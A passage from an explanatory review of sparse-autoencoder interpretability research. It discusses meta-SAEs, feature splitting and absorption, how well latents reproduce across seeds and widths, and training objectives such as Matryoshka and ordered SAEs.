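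A commenter pointed out one reason for the difference. A meta-SAE gives every decoder direction equal weight, however rarely the latent fires, whereas an SAE trained on text gets far more examples of common concepts than of rare ones. The meta-SAE should therefore represent common concepts more coarsely, and rare ones more finely, than the SAE does.

Bussmann and colleagues also tried to use meta-latents to edit what GPT-2 small predicts about cities. They adapted RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a successful edit that might place Paris in Japan while its language remains French. The full test scores both the intended change and the absence of side effects. The meta-SAE version was an informal case study of Tokyo, Paris and Cairo that compared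 only the probabilities of the candidate answers.

Silencing the Tokyo latent and activating the Paris latent changed all four attributes, so the model placed Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. The meta-SAE made it possible to change only some of these attributes. The Tokyo latent has four meta-latents and the Paris latent has five, and they share "city references". Bussmann and colleagues removed "city references", "names starting with T" and "references to Japan" from the Tokyo latent and added a Paris meta-latent for features of Romance-language words. The model then favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

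After the edit, the model still preferred Japan as the country, but it gave "Japan" less than three times the probability of "France", down from over 300 times. The labels don't explain this result well either, since the edit removed "references to Japan". Removing the same three meta-latents but adding the one for "-us" substrings instead made the model place Tokyo in France but still in Asia. The authors found no satisfactory explanation for this effect.

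They found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. The combinations that worked changed the currency alone, the currency and language, the currency, language and country, or all four attributes. None changed the country without also changing the language. This is finer control than exchanging whole latents, but far from separate control of each attribute. Nobody measured what else the edits did to the model.

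### The case against canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones). Researchers had hoped that a sufficiently wide SAE would find such a set.

Inserting novel latents from a wider SAE into a narrow one lowers its error, so the narrow SAE is incomplete. The latents in a wide SAE are not atomic, because they break into interpretable meta-latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They blame the sparsity penalty, which rewards latents that combine features, and therefore expect that training larger SAEs alone will not help.

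This conclusion goes beyond the experiments in one respect. Every SAE in the stitching chain was incomplete relative to the next, but there was no wider SAE to compare the widest with, and the main meta-SAE decomposed a single dictionary. The conclusion holds at every width only if latents start to combine before the dictionary is complete. That is likely for these SAEs, given how many latents rare concepts seem to need, but it is an extrapolation. Uniqueness receives the least attention. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, later found that two large SAEs differing only in their random seed shared just 30 per cent of their latents.

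The practical advice is to choose an SAE's width to suit the task, and to try several widths. Leask and colleagues support this with two experiments on the GPT-2 SAEs. In the first, called sparse probing, they trained a simple classifier to detect a known property, such as the sentiment of an Amazon review or the language of a text, from the activation of a single latent or the best 50 latents. Across eight data sets, accuracy had no consistent relation to width.

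The second experiment, targeted probe perturbation, measures how cleanly a concept can be removed. For each class in a data set, such as each profession, one trains a classifier on the model's activations and finds the latents most relevant to it. Let $D_{ij}$ be the accuracy that the classifier for class $j$ loses when the latents chosen for class $i$ are set to zero. The score is

$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \ne j} D_{ij}$$

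The score is high when removing a concept's latents makes that concept's classifier worse but has little effect on the others. On two data sets, with up to 50 latents removed, scores generally fell as the SAEs grew wider, though not at every step.

That trend is now weak evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the removal test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents removed, the standard deviation of the scores was 23 per cent of their mean. With 500 removed, scores fell as SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one. Chanin concludes that the test "should not be used to evaluate SAEs". Single-latent probing varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.2 per cent of the mean, but a difference in accuracy of less than about 0.035 between two single runs could still be noise.

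The advice therefore rests mainly on the probing results, which support it well enough, since one has to try several widths if the best one varies between data sets. The pattern may also depend on how the SAE is trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) compared widths of about 4,000 to 65,000 on Gemma 2 2B. Existing designs often did worse on tasks as width increased, while Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together, mostly held steady or improved. However, this evaluation also used the removal test.

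### What counts as an atom?

A commenter on the meta-SAE post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE might be trainable even on an ideal SAE, if the data contained rare events or properties that could be dropped with little increase in error. The existence of a decomposition would then prove nothing about the units. The commenter wanted a mathematical statement of the properties that SAE or meta-SAE latents should have.

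Nanda answered that the latents of an idealised SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. He was not sure such an SAE was possible or even desirable. He saw the contribution as showing that latents can be decomposed, not that meta-SAEs are the best way to decompose them.

A rough calculation supports part of this reply. If the 49,152 directions were random, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5 per cent of a typical direction in 768 dimensions. Training the meta-latents would raise that figure, but not to anywhere near 55 per cent, so the decoder directions must be related to one another.

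But units can be related without being divisible. A model might compute with Monday and Tuesday each as a whole, even though they share a direction. Nanda's standard rules this out by definition, because under it any shared structure is a failure of atomicity. Someone who thinks real features come in families can therefore reject the conclusion without disputing the 55 per cent figure.

Bussmann and colleagues raise a similar issue using a distinction from the philosophy of concepts. On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts, so "German" would be part of "Einstein". On the inferential model, concepts are only connected, so "Einstein" leads to "German" without containing it. Latents would then be nodes in a network of relations that may run in circles, with no bottom level. The authors sympathise with containment when they call some latents more atomic than others,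 but they take no position on which model applies.

The researchers are equally cautious about the meta-latents. A meta-SAE as wide as the original SAE would learn the same latents again, so width matters for a meta-SAE just as it does for an ordinary SAE. They suggest that meta-latents may themselves be common combinations, and would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. The part of the Einstein latent that the meta-latents leave out might be unique to Einstein, or it might be divisible too.

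Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, treats decomposability as a fault to remove during training. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, whose loss includes a penalty for each latent that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty fades as the reconstruction gets worse. On GPT-2 large, a moderate penalty reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5 per cent and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6 per cent, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent. The strongest penalty increased the correlation. Levinson suggests that a penalty this strong forces directions apart even when they have something real in common, and concedes that a separate latent for Einstein may be justified.

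A meta-SAE breaks a latent for Einstein into broader concepts, such as science and Germany. Levinson's penalty unexpectedly did the opposite, dividing a latent for "too" into two narrower ones, for excess and for "also". Both kinds of split count as progress towards atomic latents.

The Einstein latent may also be a blend that the 0.7 cut-off misclassifies as novel, a possibility the authors do not discuss. Its closest match in the 3,072-latent SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.39, but the meta-SAE decomposes it into science, fame and Germany, and the narrower SAE has latents for all three. The same latent could therefore support both halves of the argument, as new information and as a recombination of old information.

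Both may be partly true, and the insertion test could show in what proportion. Inserting the Einstein latent would raise the error if the six nearest narrow latents were perpendicular and fired in the right amounts, because they could then reproduce about 71 per cent of its direction. Inserting it would lower the error if each pair of those latents overlapped with a cosine of just 0.1, because they could then reproduce only about 47 per cent. Bussmann and colleagues do not report running this test.

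## Theory and later measurements: is splitting permanent?

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete, and meta-SAEs test whether its latents are atomic. To test uniqueness, one can train two SAEs of the same width on the same model and count the latents they share. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94 per cent of latents in GPT-2 SAEs of equal width. Paulo and Belrose reported only 30 per cent for a 131,000-latent SAE on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

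### Same width, different seeds

These figures come from very different SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides an intermediate case. It applies the same matching rule as Leask and colleagues to 96 GPT-2 SAEs trained with different random seeds, but these SAEs replace the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. The table also includes Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Pythia-160M, another small model.

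| Model and site | Width | Sparsity | Match required (cosine of about 0.7 or more) | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | The 2024 series | L1 | Nearest decoder direction | 94% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | TopK | Nearest decoder direction | About 75% |
| Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | TopK | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | TopK | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 30% |

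Paulo and Belrose's rule is the strictest. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoders and once on the decoders. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The one-to-one requirement explains little of the gap, though, because their result barely changed when they used nearest neighbours instead. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the two rules matched nearly the same latents.

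The design of the SAE seems to matter more. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they widened their Pythia SAEs, and that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The 94 per cent figure comes from L1 SAEs that were also narrower than Paulo and Belrose's. The two headline figures are therefore compatible, but neither is a general estimate of how reproducible SAEs are.

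The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared their latents with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent matched strictly after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with mostly different latents. But a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low overlap on Pythia, since Paulo and Belrose trained those SAEs on 8 billion tokens.

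Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One of the Pythia SAEs has a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE is only 0.10. Even across nine seeds, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in just one SAE.

In GPT-2, most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable ones fired less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones) and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also spanned roughly the same subspace in each SAE. Different seeds apparently divide that subspace along different axes, so the latents that vary between runs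 are mainly ones that contribute little individually.

### Why an optimal dictionary loses its parents

The training objective could impose the same distortion on every seed, so agreement between seeds does not show that latents correspond to the model's own units. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under the L1 loss. The analysis leaves out the encoder and gives each input the non-negative activations that minimise the loss.

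One consequence is that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only while another is active. Suppose a parent latent fires on all dogs and a child latent fires only on labradors. Call their activations $f_p$ and $f_c$ and their directions $d_p$ and $d_c$. For a small number $\varepsilon$, their joint contribution can also be written as

$$f_p d_p + f_c d_c = (f_p - \varepsilon f_c)\,d_p + f_c\,(d_c + \varepsilon d_p)$$

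This moves a little of the parent's direction into the child and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The parent's activation falls by $\varepsilon f_c$. The child's new direction has a length of about $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two original directions. Scaling it back to length 1 raises the child's activation by about $\varepsilon f_c \cos\theta$, so the sum of activations changes by

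$$-\varepsilon f_c\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This is negative unless the two directions are identical, so the original pair cannot be optimal. The argument holds only if the parent is active whenever the child is, because on an input where the child fired alone, the parent's activation would already be zero and could not fall.

If this shift continues, the parent "dog" latent can stop firing on labradors, with the child's direction including everything the parent used to contribute. David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 as feature absorption. For instance, a latent for words starting with S may not fire on "short" because a latent for that word fires instead. If parent and child are perpendicular and both fire at strength 1, absorption saves as much L1 penalty as the combined "blue square" latent did.

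Feature splitting instead removes the overlap by giving each kind of dog its own latent and dropping the general one. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general latent remains but covers only the dogs that no other latent does. In both cases, the latents no longer fire together, which makes them stable under the L1 loss.

With enough width, latents keep splitting until each input needs at most one. If two latents with different directions reconstruct an input together, a single latent pointing in the direction of their sum can do so with less total activation, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. In the limit, the dictionary has one latent for each direction from the learned offset in which activations lie. Inputs very close to the offset need no latent. Real SAEs are nowhere near this limit, but it shows that the L1 loss alone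 does not make splitting stop at a list of basic concepts.

Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents, none violated it on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, so the test can detect them. The test is fairly lenient, though, because a pair can pass if the child fires without its parent on only a few inputs. The weekday latents in the largest GPT-2 SAE show that a loose hierarchy can survive even under an L1 penalty.

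On this account, splitting is poor evidence about how the model organises concepts. Even if a model represented "dog" and "labrador" as separate directions, an L1 dictionary would still tend to merge them. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they apply to idealised dictionary learning, not to any particular encoder.

### The case for recoverable atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every representation in the model is a sum of directions from one fixed set of "atoms", with at most $K$ atoms active on any input. If the inputs cover the combinations of atoms thoroughly enough, the set is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active entries, and a smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active entries on some inputs to describe every input exactly.

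An SAE always has too few latents to include every atom. Peng and colleagues' "recovery principle" states that a narrow SAE with the right sparsity still learns the most common atoms, and that a wider one keeps them and adds rarer ones. Formally, with atoms ranked by how often they occur, an SAE of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the proportion of inputs that contain atom $i$, the sum covers all atoms outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. An atom is therefore safe if it is common compared with all the atoms the dictionary leaves out.

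They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for both. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words work better as soon as one thing sometimes appears without the other. A child feature never appears without its parent, since every labrador is a dog, but Peng and colleagues prove a version of the principle here too. It guarantees latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child, although their directions may differ from the atoms' directions.

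The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the width. Simulated SAEs recovered far more, so the experiments matter more than the bound.

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, Nemotron and a model from Google's Gemini family. These models produce one vector for a whole text, whereas the GPT-2 SAEs used a vector for each token. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, 72.6 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE had a match in every wider Gemini SAE. For the Nemotron SAE of the same size, the figure was 69.4 per cent.

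A child latent can keep its parent's direction after a split, so correlated activations are better evidence of persistence than similar directions. By that measure, 59.7 per cent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron latents persisted. Most latents at this width therefore seem to survive in a recognisable form, which suggests that widening a dictionary does not split every latent.

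Some parents disappeared and then returned. For words beginning with "a", the table shows the share of words on which the broadest "a" latent in the Gemini SAE fired, grouped by their first two letters:

| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents had taken over most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions still included part of the general "a" direction, so Peng and colleagues call them molecules. The widest SAE had both latents for the individual two-letter prefixes and a general latent that fired on nearly all the words. On this account, splitting is a middle stage in which the dictionary has enough room for parent-child combinations but not enough for the parent and every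 child to have their own latents.

However, the number of active latents grew with width in these experiments. It was 32 up to a width of 4,096, then 64, then 128 for the two widest SAEs. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from forcing SAEs to be too sparse. The dip's disappearance also weakens the evidence that width alone makes parents reappear. Training the widest SAE with 32 active latents would help separate the effects of width and sparsity.

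### Where the theories part

The two theories disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different training objectives. The L1 penalty grows with every unit of activation, so moving part of the parent into the child always lowers the loss, however small the penalty. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize activation and only limits the number of active latents to $k$. If $k$ is large enough, "dog" and "labrador" can be active together without displacing another latent. Merging them makes room for another latent when $k$ is too small, so training again favors splitting.

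The theories also make different assumptions about the data. Dorrell does not assume a true set of features, so the rays in the wide limit may not correspond to anything the model uses. Peng and colleagues assume that atoms exist and work out what an SAE should find. Persistent latents support that assumption but do not prove it, because a consistent bias in training could produce the same latents at several widths.

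The conditions in the 2024 GPT-2 series favour splitting on either account. The SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, and L0 stayed almost constant from a width of 3,072 upwards, so the wider SAEs had far more latents but used hardly any more of them on each input. The splitting that Bussmann and Leask saw may therefore depend partly on how sparsity was set, as well as on width. Peng and colleagues suspect the same of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, whose sparsity penalty they think was too high.

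Still, a larger $k$ may not be a complete solution. Paulo and Belrose found that increasing $k$ reduced the overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds. If the extra active latents helped SAEs find the same atoms, the overlap should have grown. However, they worked with feedforward layers, where the right $k$ may be quite different. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream, which the GPT-2 experiments used. For now, the best evidence that splitting can be reversed comes from text embeddings and TopK SAEs, and it may not hold for L1 SAEs on a language model.

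### Changing the training objective

Researchers have also tried to protect general latents directly. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once, each made up of the first $m$ latents for some $m$ in a set $\mathcal{M}$. Its reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Suppose "punctuation mark" is in the smallest dictionary and "comma" appears only in a larger one. If the general latent stopped firing on commas, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct them badly, so absorption now has a cost. In a toy model with known parents and children, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE's parent latent went silent when a child fired, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

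The benefit also appears in Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, and reports that Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. It adds that Matryoshka training doesn't fully solve these problems.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by ending a nested dictionary at every latent. This gives each latent a definite rank, whereas Matryoshka training leaves latents within each group interchangeable. On Gemma 2 2B, this made the order of latents more consistent between seeds. The early latents also matched better than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones matched worse, which lowered the average for the whole dictionary.

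Wang and colleagues then repeated the insertion test with a much larger difference in width, adding latents from SAEs with 65,536 latents to SAEs of the same type with 4,096. They classified each latent by its effect on the MSE:

| SAE type | Lowers MSE ("novel") | Raises MSE ("reconstruction") | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73.8% | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Matryoshka | 52.7% | 11.4% | 35.9% |
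| Ordered | 33.8% | 64.8% | 1.4% |

They interpret the falling share of novel latents as evidence that ordered SAEs leave fewer gaps. The Matryoshka result does not support this trend, because many latents in its wide SAE never fired on the limited sample of text. Among the latents that changed the MSE at all, 82 per cent were novel in the Matryoshka SAE and 78 per cent in the BatchTopK SAE. Only the ordered SAE has a clearly lower share, at 34 per cent.

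Even that figure depends as much on the wide SAE as on the narrow one, because a latent can raise the error without duplicating anything. If its direction is unrelated to the narrow SAE's residual, inserting it at strength $f$ raises the squared error by about $f^2$, as a complete duplicate would. Poorly trained latents would therefore count as reconstruction latents and make the narrow SAE look more complete.

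There is some reason to suspect this in ordered SAEs, whose later latents affect fewer of the nested reconstructions. On Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs that started from the same seed but trained on different data sets kept their latents in almost exactly the same order. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later latents had moved little from their starting values. If the same happens at a width of 65,536, many of the inserted latents may be undertrained rather than redundant.

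Reconstruction error is a more direct measure of what a narrow dictionary leaves out, and the table doesn't show how much error the novel latents remove. In the main Gemma experiments, ordered SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs. Wang and colleagues say this may be due to a limited search for good training settings, but the result doesn't support the idea that the ordered dictionaries were more complete.
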